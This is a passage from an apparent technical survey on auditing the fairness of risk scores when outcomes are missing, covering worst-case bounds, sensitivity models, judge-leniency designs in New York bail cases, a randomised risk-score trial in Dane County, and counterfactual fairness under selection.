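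Missing outcomes can explain little of the difference between 3.7 and 5 points. The potential outcome in this study is what would happen if the child stayed at home, so it is missing only for children placed in foster care, and only about 2 or 3 percent of calls ended in placement. Most of the difference probably arises because the adjusted estimate compares children with the same record, while the other estimate compares children at the same risk.

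## Bounds and sensitivity analysis

An agency's records put limits on Y(0) even if the auditor assumes nothing about unrecorded causes. Split as before into untreated and treated people, the average risk without treatment is:

E[Y(0) | x,a] = (1 − π)·μ0 + π·E[Y(0) | x,a,D = 1]

The records lack only the treated people's risk, which for a yes-or-no outcome must lie between 0 and 1, so:

(1 − π)·μ0 ≤ E[Y(0) | x,a] ≤ (1 − π)·μ0 + π

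The economist Charles Manski developed worst-case bounds of this kind starting in 1989. The width of the range equals the probability of treatment, and collecting more data does not narrow it. If an agency investigates every family with a particular record, the range runs from 0 to 1.

For the high-scoring families in the earlier false alarm, π was 0.5 in both groups, and μ0 was 0.40 in Group 0 and 0.28 in Group 1. The worst-case range for the risk is 0.20 to 0.70 in Group 0 and 0.14 to 0.64 in Group 1. Group 0's risk could therefore be as much as 56 percentage points higher than Group 1's or 44 points lower, so the auditor cannot tell whether the groups' risks differ.

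Error rates have wide ranges too. The score's false negative rate in Group 1 is highest, at 280/420 or 67 percent, if every investigated family it did not flag was at risk and no investigated family it flagged was. The rate is lowest in the opposite case, at 80/720 or 11 percent. The true rate is 20 percent.

Comparisons between two scores can still be conclusive, because only the families they disagree about affect the result. Suppose a new score and an old one disagree about 100 families, 10 of which the agency investigated. Of the other 90, the new score classifies 60 correctly and the old one 30. Even if the old score classifies all 10 investigated families correctly, the new one makes 20 fewer errors.

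*Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* proves a more general result. It gives a test of whether an existing algorithm could achieve one of the best attainable combinations of accuracy and fairness under some pattern of missing outcomes. If the algorithm could not, the paper constructs a single alternative that is more accurate for both groups and no less fair, whatever the missing outcomes are. Fairness here means making each decision at similar rates for both groups, which an auditor can measure without knowing any outcomes. The result does not cover counterfactual error rates.

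### Limiting how much riskier the treated can be

Rambachan, Coston and Kennedy (2022), in *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding*, narrow the ranges by limiting how far the risk of people with missing outcomes can differ from that of others with the same record. A ratio of 1 is unconfoundedness for Y(0), and removing the limit brings back the worst case. If investigated families were between one and two times as risky as uninvestigated ones with the same record, the ranges in the false alarm become:

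| | Group 0 | Group 1 | Truth in both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk of high-scoring families, no limit | 0.20 to 0.70 | 0.14 to 0.64 | 0.40 |
| Risk of high-scoring families, ratio of 1 to 2 | 0.40 to 0.60 | 0.28 to 0.42 | 0.40 |
| False negative rate, no limit | 10% to 58% | 11% to 67% | 20% |
| False negative rate, ratio of 1 to 2 | 14% to 23% | 19% to 30% | 20% |

The auditor can also calculate how large the ratio must be before the gap in risk could be zero. Group 1's range reaches 0.40 when the ratio is 1.86, so the auditor can conclude from the records that there is a gap only by assuming the ratio is below 1.86. In the example, the ratio is exactly 1.86 in Group 1, where workers noticed the sign of danger, and 1 in Group 0, where they missed it.

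This calculation lets the ratio differ between groups. If the auditor assumed the same ratio for both, the correction would multiply both risks by the same number and the gap would never close, however large the ratio. Assuming that staff have equal insight into both groups can therefore make a false finding look completely robust.

### Personal loans in Australia

Rambachan and colleagues applied their method to 372,346 personal loan applications to Commonwealth Bank of Australia between July 2017 and July 2019. The bank funded about a third of them, and 2 percent of the funded loans defaulted within five months. The missing outcomes depend on applicants' choices as well as the bank's, because some applicants turned down the bank's offer, perhaps after finding a better one elsewhere.

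Rambachan and colleagues trained a standard credit score on funded loans and compared its accuracy for applicants with incomes above and below the median. Under unconfoundedness, its mean squared error was 0.169 for the poorer half and 0.136 for the richer half. The ranges of possible error for the two halves began to overlap only when unfunded applicants were allowed to be up to 1.69 times as likely to default as funded applicants with the same record. The researchers write that one would have to argue for a ratio at least this high to rule out the gap. Even such a ratio would not rule it out, because overlapping ranges show only that the gap could be zero.

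The gap is also hard to interpret. If 2 percent of applicants default, a score that predicts no defaults has a squared error of only 0.02. An error of 0.14 or more suggests that the score greatly overstated the risk or that the test data contained many more defaults. Squared error also depends on how common defaults are, so the poorer half could have a larger error because more of them default. On a ranking measure that doesn't depend on the default rate, the score did about equally well for both halves, at 0.616 for the poorer and 0.603 for the richer, where guessing gives 0.5. The gap in squared error may therefore be robust to confounding and still not be evidence of unfairness.

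The choice of limit also affects who gets a loan. Rambachan and colleagues built a cautious score that used the highest risk consistent with a ratio of up to 2. If the bank funded only the least risky third of applicants, switching to this score would change the decision for 10.1 percent of all applications.

### Limits on the odds of treatment

Older methods limit how strongly unrecorded factors influenced the decision. The best known today is the marginal sensitivity model, which Tan introduced in 2006. Let π(x,a,u) be the chance of treatment for someone with record (x,a) and unrecorded factor u. The odds of treatment are the chance of receiving it divided by the chance of not receiving it. As *Sharp Sensitivity Analysis for Inverse Propensity Weighting via Quantile Balancing* (2021) explains, the model assumes that learning u could change these odds by at most a factor of Λ:

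1/Λ ≤ [π(x,a,u)/(1 − π(x,a,u))] / [π(x,a)/(1 − π(x,a))] ≤ Λ

If the agency investigates half of the families with a certain record, the odds of investigation are 1. With Λ = 2, the odds for a particular family can be from 1/2 to 2, so its chance of investigation is between 1/3 and 2/3. Λ = 1 means unrecorded factors make no difference to the odds.

Rosenbaum's 1987 model compares two people with the same record and limits the ratio of their odds of treatment to Γ. If everyone's odds are instead limited to within a factor of Λ of the average for people with that record, two people's odds can differ by a factor of up to Λ², so Rosenbaum's model is stricter when Γ equals Λ.

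The required number also depends on what u stands for. *Sensitivity analysis for inverse probability weighting estimators via the percentile bootstrap* (2017) lets treatment depend on the potential outcome itself, while other versions allow any unrecorded factor. The workers in Group 1 investigated 80 percent of high-scoring families with the sign of danger and 20 percent of those without it, which amounts to 65 percent of at-risk families and 40 percent of harmless ones. The smallest limits that allow for this behaviour are:

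| What u stands for | Marginal model (Λ) | Rosenbaum's model (Γ) |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the call included the sign | 4 | 16 |
| Whether the family would have a new report, Y(0) | 1.86 | 2.79 |

The figure of 1.86 equals the risk ratio in the previous method. By Bayes' rule, the odds of treatment for people with Y(0) = 1, divided by the average odds, equal the risk of the treated divided by the risk of the untreated. Rambachan and colleagues prefer to limit outcomes because they find it hard to reason about how unrecorded factors influenced judges, doctors or managers. But for a yes-or-no outcome, the two approaches require nearly the same judgement about how well staff can recognise risk.

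*Robust Sensitivity Analysis via Augmented Percentile Bootstrap* (2025) objects to using one Λ for every family. Suppose a child can be heard screaming in a few calls, and workers investigate 99 percent of those calls. If the average investigation rate for families with the same record is 50 percent, Λ must be 99. Applying this limit to every family would widen the ranges nearly to the worst case, even though most calls contain nothing so alarming.

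### Patients who would die without a drug

In their audit, Byun and colleagues estimated untreated risk from data that predate Paxlovid, but they still could not directly determine whether doctors gave the drug to the patients who needed it. They therefore looked for bounds on P(D = 1 | Y(0) = 1, A = a), the share of patients treated among those in each group who would die without treatment.

These limits can be narrow when death is common. If 90 of 100 patients would die untreated and doctors treat 50, at most 10 of those 50 would survive without treatment. Doctors therefore treat between 40 and 50 of the 90, or 44 to 56 percent. Among COVID-19 outpatients, death was much rarer than treatment. The treated patients could have included all or none of those who would have died untreated, so the range was uninformative.

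Byun and colleagues then added a limit, γ, on the ratio between the chance of treatment for patients who would survive untreated and the chance for patients with the same record who would die untreated. They used a national database that included more than 7 million people with confirmed COVID-19. Among patients who would die untreated, the treatment rate was lower for Black patients than for white patients at any γ up to 1.11, and lower than for Asian patients at any γ up to 1.21.

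To judge these numbers, they treated diabetes as if it were unrecorded. Having diabetes changed a patient's predicted chance of treatment by a factor of at most 1.09, given the rest of the record. They concluded that the disparities were real unless some unrecorded factor influenced treatment more than diabetes did.

That is useful evidence, but a limit of 1.11 leaves little room for error. Doctors would reach that limit if they treated 50 percent of the patients who would die and 45 percent of patients with the same record who would live. Two unrecorded factors as influential as diabetes could together change the chance of treatment by a factor of about 1.19, though γ would be that high only if the factors almost perfectly predicted who would die. The estimates of untreated risk are also a weak point, because Paxlovid reached American patients in December 2021, as the milder Omicron variant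 was spreading.

### Justifying a limit

Benchmarks like the one for diabetes are the most common way to justify a limit. *Sensitivity Analysis for Causal ML* (2025), a case study at the travel company Booking.com, recommends them when analysts don't know how strong an unrecorded factor is but can judge whether it is likely to matter more than a recorded one. Benchmarks work best when the institution records the main reasons for its decisions. If a hotline recorded a family's address but not what the caller said, a benchmark based on the address would make the unrecorded factors look weaker than they are.

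Benchmarking against recorded characteristics can also weaken the case for a finding. In *Reevaluating Causal Estimation Methods with Data from a Product Release* (2026), an unrecorded factor that explained 1.31 percent of the remaining variation in both treatment and outcome could reduce one estimated effect to zero, and some recorded characteristics had considerably more influence than that. According to the study, the actual bias might be much smaller, because the calculation assumed a stronger link between influence on treatment and influence on outcome than the data showed for recorded characteristics.

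Outcomes observed for everyone are another source of evidence. Rambachan and colleagues suggest using a refused applicant's record on other debts, such as a credit card, to bound the probability that the applicant would have defaulted on the loan. This requires assuming that the other debts are as informative about refused applicants as about accepted ones.

Studies of similar institutions can also help in choosing the limit. In the New York bail research, the model fitted to released defendants predicted less misconduct than was estimated from near-random assignment. Taken at face value, this gap implies that, compared with released defendants of the same race and record, detained white defendants were about 1.5 times as risky and detained Black defendants about twice as risky. The calculation is crude, partly because the model ignored race, but it suggests that a limit of 2 is not excessive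 and that the ratio can differ between groups.

### How fragile different measures are

*The Fragility of Fairness* (Fawkes, Andrews and colleagues, 2024) examines which fairness measures are most sensitive to three faults in data: outcomes that are poor substitutes for what the institution cares about, people missing from the data, and decisions by the institution that change the outcome. Y(0) addresses the third fault. All 14 standard datasets examined in the paper had at least one of these faults, and about 60 percent had all three.

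The method uses only each person's group, outcome and prediction. The analyst draws a causal graph of the fault and sets a limit on its severity. A computer then searches for the largest and smallest values of the fairness measure that fit the data. The researchers trained three kinds of model to satisfy various fairness measures on each dataset, then calculated how unfair the models could be.

Demographic parity, which requires equal rates of positive predictions in each group, was the most robust. Equal error rates were more fragile, and predictive parity, which requires predictions to be equally reliable for each group, was the most fragile. In a test on American census data, the gap in equalized odds could reach its largest possible value when up to 5 percent of outcomes were allowed to be wrong and up to 5 percent of people to be missing.

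This ranking is a poor guide to choosing a measure. Demographic parity is robust because it does not depend on outcomes, so it cannot show whether a score misses a larger share of at-risk families in one group than in another. The ranges also describe the worst-case arrangement of errors, and auditors with detailed records can often narrow them.

Fawkes and colleagues also show how much one extra assumption can matter. Records of reoffending miss people whom the police never caught. Suppose that every recorded offence is real and that, within each group, a reoffender's chance of being caught is unrelated to the score's prediction. The recorded reoffenders are then a representative sample of all reoffenders, so the false negative rate calculated from them is correct however many were missed. Without the second assumption, the same data allow a wide range of false negative rates. Fawkes and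 colleagues warn that unrealistic assumptions can create "a false sense of security", and advise analysts to start with as few as possible and add others one at a time.

### Reporting the limit in an audit

Under several recent proposals, analysts would report how much confounding it would take to overturn a conclusion. *Nonparametric Sensitivity Analysis for Unobserved Confounding with Survival Outcomes* (2025) divides this task into two steps. The analyst finds the weakest confounding that would reverse the conclusion, then judges whether confounding that strong is plausible. In a fairness audit, the first step is a calculation, but judging plausibility requires someone who knows how the staff make decisions.

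A sensitivity analysis may need to report more than one number. *confoundvis* (2026), which describes a software package, gives a medical example in which an unrecorded factor needed an odds ratio of 6.37 to eliminate an effect but only 3.39 to reduce it to a chosen practical threshold. An auditor who tolerates gaps of up to five points should likewise report how strong an unrecorded factor would have to be to reduce the gap to five points, as well as to eliminate it.

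*Causal Evidentiary Governance for High-Risk Machine Learning Systems* (Kareem and Çeliktaş, 2026) builds the calculation into a compliance check. An institution commits to a causal graph in advance, and the auditor recalculates a measure of discrimination at several strengths of confounding. The measure concerns changes to the protected attribute rather than the decision. In a test on simulated loan applicants with discrimination against women built in, the system failed the check at every strength up to the maximum of 1.5.

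This shows that the procedure works on a large, deliberately planted effect, but not that 1.5 is a demanding test, because the researchers did not compare it with the influence of any recorded factor. The choice of graph mattered far more. When they left out the arrow for direct discrimination, the measure fell from 0.43 to 0.012, well below the threshold of 0.05, and the system would have passed. An institution could therefore pass by committing to a convenient graph, and varying the strength of confounding would not reveal the problem.

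*Causal Humility* (Zanna, Ferreira and colleagues, 2026) proposes attaching a "Causal Card" to each fairness claim. The card lists the claim's main assumptions and omissions, classifies the claim as stable, assumption-sensitive or unresolved, and records what the institution did in response. The paper insists that failing to find unfairness under one causal model does not prove fairness. The card would improve on reports that only pass or fail a system, but its categories have no numerical thresholds, so an institution could call a finding stable after considering only very weak confounding.

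*Fairness Auditing After Model Updating* (2026), which deals with sampling error rather than confounding, recommends that auditors fix the acceptable margin before they see the results and allow an inconclusive verdict. Auditors could do the same with the limit on confounding, which would stop them from choosing whichever value gives the answer they want.

### An assumption about an assumption

One objection to sensitivity analysis is that its limit is as untestable as unconfoundedness. Byun and colleagues acknowledge that data cannot reveal γ. An institution's own auditor can therefore declare the system fair by choosing a low limit, and a critic can dismiss the same evidence by choosing a high one. Benchmarking the limit against recorded factors does not solve this problem, because unrecorded factors may not resemble them.

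Defenders can reply that an auditor who assumes unconfoundedness has also chosen a limit, a ratio of exactly 1, usually without defending it. Reporting the value at which a conclusion changes does not require anyone to choose a limit, and it shows what the two sides disagree about. In the false alarm, they would have to argue about whether investigated families were at least 1.86 times as risky as uninvestigated ones with the same record. Call workers and their supervisors could contribute to that argument.

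The reply is convincing only if readers know how the number is defined. The same behaviour by the same workers corresponds to 1.86 in one model and 16 in another, so a report that a finding holds "up to 3" means little without the definition. Auditors should also say whether they let the limit differ between groups, because a false gap can appear to withstand any amount of confounding if the limit is the same for every group.

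## Randomised and near-random decisions as a substitute

If an agency decides by lot which families to investigate, an auditor does not have to argue about how much riskier the investigated families are. The result of a draw is unrelated to danger at home, whether or not anyone recorded the danger, so in a large enough sample the investigated and uninvestigated families have the same mix of potential outcomes. Unconfoundedness holds by design, and positivity holds if every family had some chance of each decision. The auditor can then test a score against Y(0) using only the uninvestigated families.

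Institutions seldom randomise decisions about detention or investigation. A court that drew lots would jail some people it thought harmless and release some it thought dangerous, and a hotline that did so would leave some children in homes that worried its workers. The law also usually requires an individual judgement. Imai, Jiang and colleagues (2020), in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*, describe a consensus in the United States that courts should avoid detaining people before trial unless the risks of release are high enough, which is hard to reconcile with jailing anyone by lot. These objections are weaker when staff have no strong view about a case, or when there are too few places for everyone who qualifies.

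### Partial lotteries

If 300 people qualify for a training course with 100 places, a lottery is arguably the fairest way to fill it. The losers' outcomes then show Y(0) and the winners' show Y(1). If some winners turn down their places, the researcher should still compare all the winners with all the losers, because those who accept may be more motivated than those who decline. The results apply only to people who entered the lottery.

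An agency can also randomise its decisions near a threshold. Suppose a county investigates every family that scores above 0.6, no family that scores below 0.4, and a random half of those in between. If two groups each have 200 families in the middle band, the county does not investigate 100 families in each group. If 30 of those 100 have a new report in one group and 45 in the other, the same scores correspond to different risks in the two groups.

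The county can also work out that if it investigated only families above 0.6, it would miss about 60 at-risk families in the band in the first group and 90 in the second. But it could not calculate either group's false negative rate, because that requires the total number of at-risk families, including those above 0.6 that it always investigates.

### Judges with different release rates

Many courts assign cases to judges almost at random. Detention still depends on what the judge notices about the defendant, but if some judges release more people than others, a defendant's chance of release also depends on which judge they happen to get.

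Researchers who use the chance assignment of judges replace the assumption that the decision is unconfounded with three other conditions. The court must assign cases as if at random, so that every judge's defendants have the same average Y(0). The judge must affect the outcome only through the decision to detain or release. Lenient and strict judges must also be similar enough that the lenient judges' results are informative about people whom strict judges detain.

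Economists have used the same design to study doctors, patent examiners and child welfare investigators (Kolesár, Montiel Olea and Roth, *Evaluating Counterfactual Policies Using Instruments*, 2025). The condition that the decision maker affects outcomes only through the decision is harder to accept for investigators than for bail judges. An investigator who rarely removes children may also be better at calming a family or finding it help, and either could prevent harm without a removal. A New York bail hearing usually lasts a few minutes, so the judge has little chance to affect the defendant in other ways.

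In a hypothetical court, three judges each hear 1,000 randomly assigned defendants from the same group. D = 1 means detention, and Y(0) = 1 means the defendant would commit misconduct if released.

| Judge | Released | Misconduct among those released | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 500 | 100 | 20% |
| Middling | 700 | 182 | 26% |
| Lenient | 900 | 288 | 32% |

The misconduct rate rises by 6 points for every 20-point increase in the release rate. Extending that trend to a judge who releases everyone gives an estimate of 35 percent for the group's average Y(0). An auditor who treated released defendants as typical would pool the three judges' results and get 570 out of 2,100, or 27 percent.

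Each judge's error rates can be calculated using the group's average rate of misconduct if released. At 35 percent, 650 of the middling judge's 1,000 defendants would commit no misconduct if released. The judge released 518 of them and detained the other 132, or 20 percent. An auditor who used the 27 percent figure would calculate a detention rate of 29 percent among harmless defendants.

The extrapolation matters only for the 100 defendants the lenient judge detained. The straight line implies that 62 of them would have committed misconduct if released, but the records of released defendants cannot confirm this.

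### Bail in New York

Arnold and colleagues used this method to estimate the corrected racial gap in New York release rates given earlier, which was 4.2 points, down from 6.8 before correction. Their data cover 268 judges who rotated through day and night shifts in the city's five county courthouses between 2008 and 2013. Police usually brought people to court soon after arrest, so neither police nor lawyers could easily predict which judge would hear a case. The researchers compared judges who worked in the same courtroom on the same shift and weekday in the same month.

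They checked whether lenient judges got different kinds of defendants. Most differences were small, although the overall test for Black defendants came fairly close to detecting a pattern, with a p-value of 0.10. They then extrapolated to universal release in three ways:

| Shape of the extrapolation | Risk, white defendants | Risk, Black defendants | Gap in release at equal risk |
|---|---|---|---|
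| Straight line | 33.8% | 40.0% | 5.4 points |
| Quadratic curve | 31.9% | 39.4% | 5.4 points |
| Line fitted mainly to the most lenient judges | 34.6% | 43.6% | 4.2 points |

The gap is smallest in the last row because the estimated difference in risk is largest there and so accounts for more of the original disparity. If the white risk is 34.6 percent, the Black risk would have to be 51.6 percent for the gap to disappear.

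Arnold and colleagues also tested the extrapolation on the misconduct predicted from each defendant's record, which they could calculate for everyone. The version in the last row used data only from released defendants, and its estimates were close to the known averages for all defendants, although the estimate for white defendants was off by slightly more than sampling error would explain. This is good evidence that the method works when released and detained defendants differ in recorded ways, but weaker evidence that it works when they differ in ways that judges notice in court and nobody writes down.

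By the same version's estimates, 87 percent of the judges released white defendants more often than Black defendants of equal risk. The gap was 1.0 point for people charged with property offences and 10.7 points for those charged with violent ones, though the second figure is imprecise.

### Comparing an algorithm with stricter judges

Researchers can also use differences between judges to test an algorithm without extrapolating to universal release. Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018) did this in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* with New York cases from the same years, about 758,000 of which involved a release decision. Their main outcome was failure to appear in court, the only risk that New York law required bail judges to consider.

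They started with the defendants whom lenient judges had released, and had an algorithm choose which of them to detain until its release rate matched that of stricter judges. In the invented court, the algorithm would detain 200 of the 900 defendants the lenient judge released, all of whose outcomes are on record. If 130 of those 200 had committed misconduct, 158 cases would remain among the other 700. The middling judge also released 700 people from an equivalent pool, and 182 of them committed misconduct, so the algorithm would have done better at the same release rate.

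This comparison never requires the outcome of a detained defendant. But the lenient judge had already removed 100 people, perhaps because of something the algorithm could not detect, so it tests the algorithm and the lenient judge together.

In a broader simulation, Kleinberg and colleagues estimated that an algorithm could reduce failures to appear by up to 24.7 percent without detaining more people, or detain up to 41.9 percent fewer people without more failures. They found that it could reduce racial disparities at the same time. The simulation re-ranks all defendants and releases some whom judges had detained, so it has to predict their behaviour from that of released people with similar records. These estimates therefore depend on an assumption close to unconfoundedness, whereas the comparison with stricter judges does not.

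### When judges disagree about who is risky

Many studies of this kind assume that judges rank defendants in the same order and differ only in how strict they are. A lenient judge would then release everyone whom a stricter judge would release. Kolesár and colleagues call this a stringent requirement, because judges differ in skill and in what they care about. Statistical tests often reject the assumption. One such test, applied to Massachusetts prosecutors' decisions about whether to drop minor charges, rejected it in three of nine courts.

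Arnold and colleagues' extrapolation does not require judges to agree on a ranking, but it does require some regularity across judges. In their simple model, the straight line is correct if judges' skill at recognising risk is unrelated to their leniency. Suppose the lenient judge in the invented court has no such skill and in effect detains people at random. Then 35 percent of those she releases commit misconduct, the same as in the whole group. A line fitted to the judges' rates of 20, 26 and 35 percent reaches 38 percent at universal release, above the true rate of 35 percent.

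Kolesár and colleagues reanalysed the New York data without extrapolating. Each judge's results give a worst-case range for the average Y(0), and because all the judges draw from the same pool, the true average must fall within all of them. In the original invented court, the ranges are 10 to 60 percent for the strict judge, 18 to 48 percent for the middling one and 29 to 39 percent for the lenient one, so the average must be between 29 and 39 percent.

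For New York, this method gives a risk of 28.1 to 39.2 percent for white defendants and 32.3 to 43.5 percent for Black defendants. The gap in release at equal risk is between 4.0 and 8.2 points, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.0 to 9.6. The finding of a racial gap therefore holds without any assumption about how judges rank defendants. The 4.2-point estimate also looks conservative, since it is based on a Black risk of 43.6 percent, which is at about the top of the range.

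Disagreement matters much more for forecasting a new policy. Kolesár and colleagues considered a quota that would make the strictest 90 percent of judges release as many people as the most lenient 10 percent. Researchers cannot predict from random assignment alone how the newly released would behave, because the stricter judges might fill the quota with people whom no judge had released before. The misconduct rate among newly released Black defendants could be anything from 0 to 100 percent.

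They narrowed this to between 45 and 58 percent by assuming a limit on how often stricter and more lenient judges would disagree. They based the limit on appeal judges in São Paulo, who decide cases in panels and rarely disagree. New York bail judges sit alone and decide in minutes, so they may well disagree more.

Kolesár and colleagues also tried assuming that the newly released would be riskier on average than people judges already release, and safer than those still in jail. This gave a range of 32 to 67 percent. The assumption is natural if judges predict misconduct reasonably well, but at least 20 percent of New York City judges make systematic mistakes in these predictions, according to research by Rambachan described in Courthouse News' *Can algorithms help judges make decisions*.

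### A trial that randomised the score

A less contentious option is to randomise whether the court sees a risk score before setting bail. Imai and colleagues describe how researchers did this in Dane County, Wisconsin. Clerks calculated the Public Safety Assessment, which uses a person's age and criminal history to score the risk of missing court, committing a new crime or committing a new violent crime. If the case number ended in an even digit, they gave the judge the scores and a recommendation. The judge then chose between release on a signed promise to return (D = 0) and cash bail (D = 1).

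In the first 1,891 cases, the score had little overall effect on decisions or on arrestees' behaviour. It may have made the judge more lenient towards women and stricter towards men rated as risky, which would have widened an existing gap between the sexes. It had no substantial effect on racial differences.

The trial randomised whether the judge received the score but left the bail decision to the judge, who also had a police officer's account of the arrest and sometimes heard from lawyers about the person's job and family. Cash bail could therefore depend on unrecorded signs of risk in both halves of the trial. A researcher also could not treat the two halves as a strict and a lenient judge and extrapolate, because the judge set cash bail at nearly the same rate in both: 25.2 percent of cases without the score and 25.6 percent with it.

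Even so, the trial can show whether the score made decisions more accurate. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, count cash bail as a false positive if the person would have stayed out of trouble after release on a signature. Nobody can count these cases, because Y(0) is missing for everyone given cash bail. But randomisation makes the share of people with Y(0) = 0 the same in both halves, and each of them got either cash bail or release. Any extra releases among them must therefore mean equally fewer false positives:

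P(D = 1, Y(0) = 0 | score) − P(D = 1, Y(0) = 0 | no score)

= P(D = 0, Y = 0 | no score) − P(D = 0, Y = 0 | score)

Every quantity on the second line is observable. Suppose that, without the score, the judge releases 500 people per 1,000 cases who stay out of trouble, and that this rises to 520 with the score. Then 20 more harmless people avoid cash bail, although we don't know how many still get it. If misconduct among released people also rises from 200 cases to 210, the score has prevented 20 errors and caused 10.

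This does not show whether the score made error rates more equal between groups. Suppose the score spares 20 harmless people per 1,000 in each of two groups. The false positive rate falls by 2.5 percentage points if 800 per 1,000 in the group are harmless, and by 4 points if 500 are. The trial does not show how many people in each group are harmless.

Ben-Michael and colleagues found no significant change in the judge's error rate when the score was provided. They also estimated how the recommendations would have performed without a judge. In cases without the score, the judge departed from the recommendations about 30 percent of the time, usually by releasing someone for whom the recommendation was cash bail, so those people's behaviour after release is on record. The comparison lacks Y(0), the outcome under release, only where the judge set cash bail against a recommendation of release,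 which was 9 percent of cases. The recommendations alone did worse than the judge, mainly because following them would have led to more unnecessary cash bail. Decisions by a large language model were also less accurate than the judge's.

These results don't require the judge's decisions to be unconfounded, but they do require the score to affect behaviour only through the choice between cash bail and a signature. That requirement could fail in Dane County. According to the summary of the trial's final report, *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Danser, Greiner and colleagues, 2024), the recommendation also covered how closely to supervise people after release. If it led to closer supervision, and supervision prevented misconduct, people released on a signature would behave differently in the two halves of the trial. Lawyers for both sides also saw the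 score, and a defence lawyer might have told a client about it.

The full trial ran from mid-2017 to the end of 2019, with two years of follow-up. Decisions moved modestly towards the recommendations. Among people who scored 5 out of 6 for the risk of a new crime, 45 percent got a signature bond when the score was available, compared with 58 percent when it was not. But 28 percent of people in the half with the score and 27 percent in the half without it committed a new crime, a difference that could be due to chance. Danser and colleagues found no significant change in days in jail or racial fairness either.

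They tentatively suggest two explanations. The score may have been poor at telling risky people from safe ones, and bail may rarely change behaviour. They estimate that bail would deter only about 5 percent of arrestees and the rest would behave the same way whatever the decision. If so, the observed outcome equals Y(0) for about 95 percent of people, and ordinary error rates in Dane County would need little correction. But the estimate must rest on more than the trial's randomisation, because nobody observes the same person under both decisions.

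### Other evidence on recommendations

Elsewhere, recommendations have had a much larger effect on decisions. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2024) studied a natural experiment in which bail judges received recommendations in some cases but not others. Lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions by 50 percent in marginal cases, perhaps because judges expected less blame if a released defendant went on to commit a violent crime. An effect this large could help a fairness audit by revealing Y(0) for people whose release depended on the recommendation, provided that lenient recommendations did not also make judges stricter with others.

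Such large shifts may be unusual. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre, 2026) reviews research on AI in the courts and concludes that decision aids have so far changed judges' pretrial and sentencing decisions only modestly, if at all. An aid that barely changes decisions gives researchers little new information about the people judges would otherwise detain.

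## When the protected attribute is the treatment

A court can randomise whether a judge sees a risk score, but nobody can randomise a defendant's race or sex. Attribute-based counterfactual fairness nonetheless requires that a person's score would have been the same had the attribute been different. Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, gave the standard its usual form. If S(a) is the score a person would receive with attribute a, then for all values of x, a, a′ and s:

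P(S(a) = s | X = x, A = a) = P(S(a′) = s | X = x, A = a)

Both sides refer to the same people, those with attribute a and record x. The left side is the score they actually receive. The right side is the score they would receive if they had always had attribute a′, including any effects this would have had on their schooling, work and record.

Leaving the protected attribute out of a model does not make the model counterfactually fair. Kusner and colleagues imagine an insurer that charges more for red cars because aggressive drivers prefer them. People of one race also prefer red cars but drive no more aggressively than anyone else, so a model that uses only the car's colour overcharges them. In a simple linear version of the example, adding race to the model fixes this because the model can then separate the preference for red cars associated with race from that associated with aggression.

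### What ignorability means for an attribute

Kusner and colleagues' main example is a law school that predicts applicants' first-year grades from their college grades and admission test scores. Suppose men in the data average 160 on the test and women 157. A man who scored 165 is five points above the average for men. In a simple causal model, sex changes the average but not a person's distance from it, so he would have scored 162 as a woman. A predictor that uses only this distance would make the same prediction for him as a man or a woman, so it is counterfactually fair according to the model.

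The calculation relies on the women in the data to show what the men would have been like as women. That is an ignorability assumption:

X(a) ⊥ A, for every a

X(a) is the record a person would have with attribute a. The record is now part of the outcome, so this condition, unlike unconfoundedness for decisions, does not hold it fixed.

Two common modelling assumptions imply that X(a), the record a person would have if their attribute were a, is independent of their actual attribute A. The first is that the noise terms, which are the unrecorded influences on different variables, are independent of one another. The second is that the attribute shares no cause with the other variables. Suppose X = f(A, U), where U stands for everything else that shapes the record. The two assumptions make A independent of U, and therefore independent of X(a) = f(a, U), which depends only on U. Under these assumptions,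 if the men in the data had been born women, their grades and scores would have had the same distribution as those of the women in the data.

### The argument from selection

Fawkes, Evans and Sejdinovic (2022), in *Selection, Ignorability and Challenges with Causal Fairness*, argue that this is rarely true of the data researchers use. Their argument has four premises:

1. A causal model can deliver counterfactual fairness only if it correctly describes what people would have been like with a different attribute.
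2. Almost all the models in this literature make the two assumptions above, and therefore imply ignorability.
3. The people in a dataset are usually a selection from a wider population, and the selection depends on the attribute and the record.
4. Selection of this kind breaks ignorability in the data, even if it holds in the wider population, unless different effects happen to cancel exactly.

If all four are true, the usual models cannot get the counterfactuals right.

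For the law school, ignorability implies that every male applicant would still have gone to college, taken the test and applied had he been born female. Fawkes and colleagues find this doubtful today and plainly false for the 1950s, when many of the men at college would not have been there had they been born female. They also imagine applicants with a disability that halves the time they can study. Anyone who applies despite this is probably exceptional, and would have done exceptionally well without the disability. Under the usual model, however, the counterfactual for an average disabled applicant is an average applicant without the disability.

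The fourth premise holds because being in the data, R = 1, is a common effect of sex and test scores if both influence who applies, so the two become related among applicants. Imagine 1,000 men and 1,000 women whose sex has no effect on their scores, so that 200 of each would score high:

| | High scorers who apply | Others who apply | High scorers among applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 100 of 200 | 100 of 800 | 50% |
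| Women | 80 of 200 | 20 of 800 | 80% |

A researcher who has data only on the applicants, and assumes ignorability, would conclude that 80 percent of the male applicants would have scored high as women. The true figure is 50 percent. The female applicants look better because discouragement kept most women with lower scores from applying.

Selecting people without regard to sex can also break strong ignorability. Suppose a dataset includes everyone who scores above a cut-off, and discrimination lowers women's scores. Had they been men, the women in the dataset would typically have scored higher than the men in it.

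Fawkes and colleagues' Proposition 3 gives the exact requirement. If ignorability holds in the population, it also holds in the data if and only if, for every record x that occurs in group a:

P(R(a) = 1 | X = x, A = a) / P(R = 1 | A = a) = P(R(a′) = 1 | X = x, A = a) / P(R = 1 | A = a′)

High-scoring men in the example have a 50 percent chance of applying, 2.5 times the average for men. If they had been women, their chance would have been 40 percent, four times the average for women. These ratios differ, so the requirement fails. It would hold if women at every score were half as likely to apply as men, so it allows discouragement that is proportional across scores. Random sampling or a full census would also satisfy it.

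### A test on the Adult dataset

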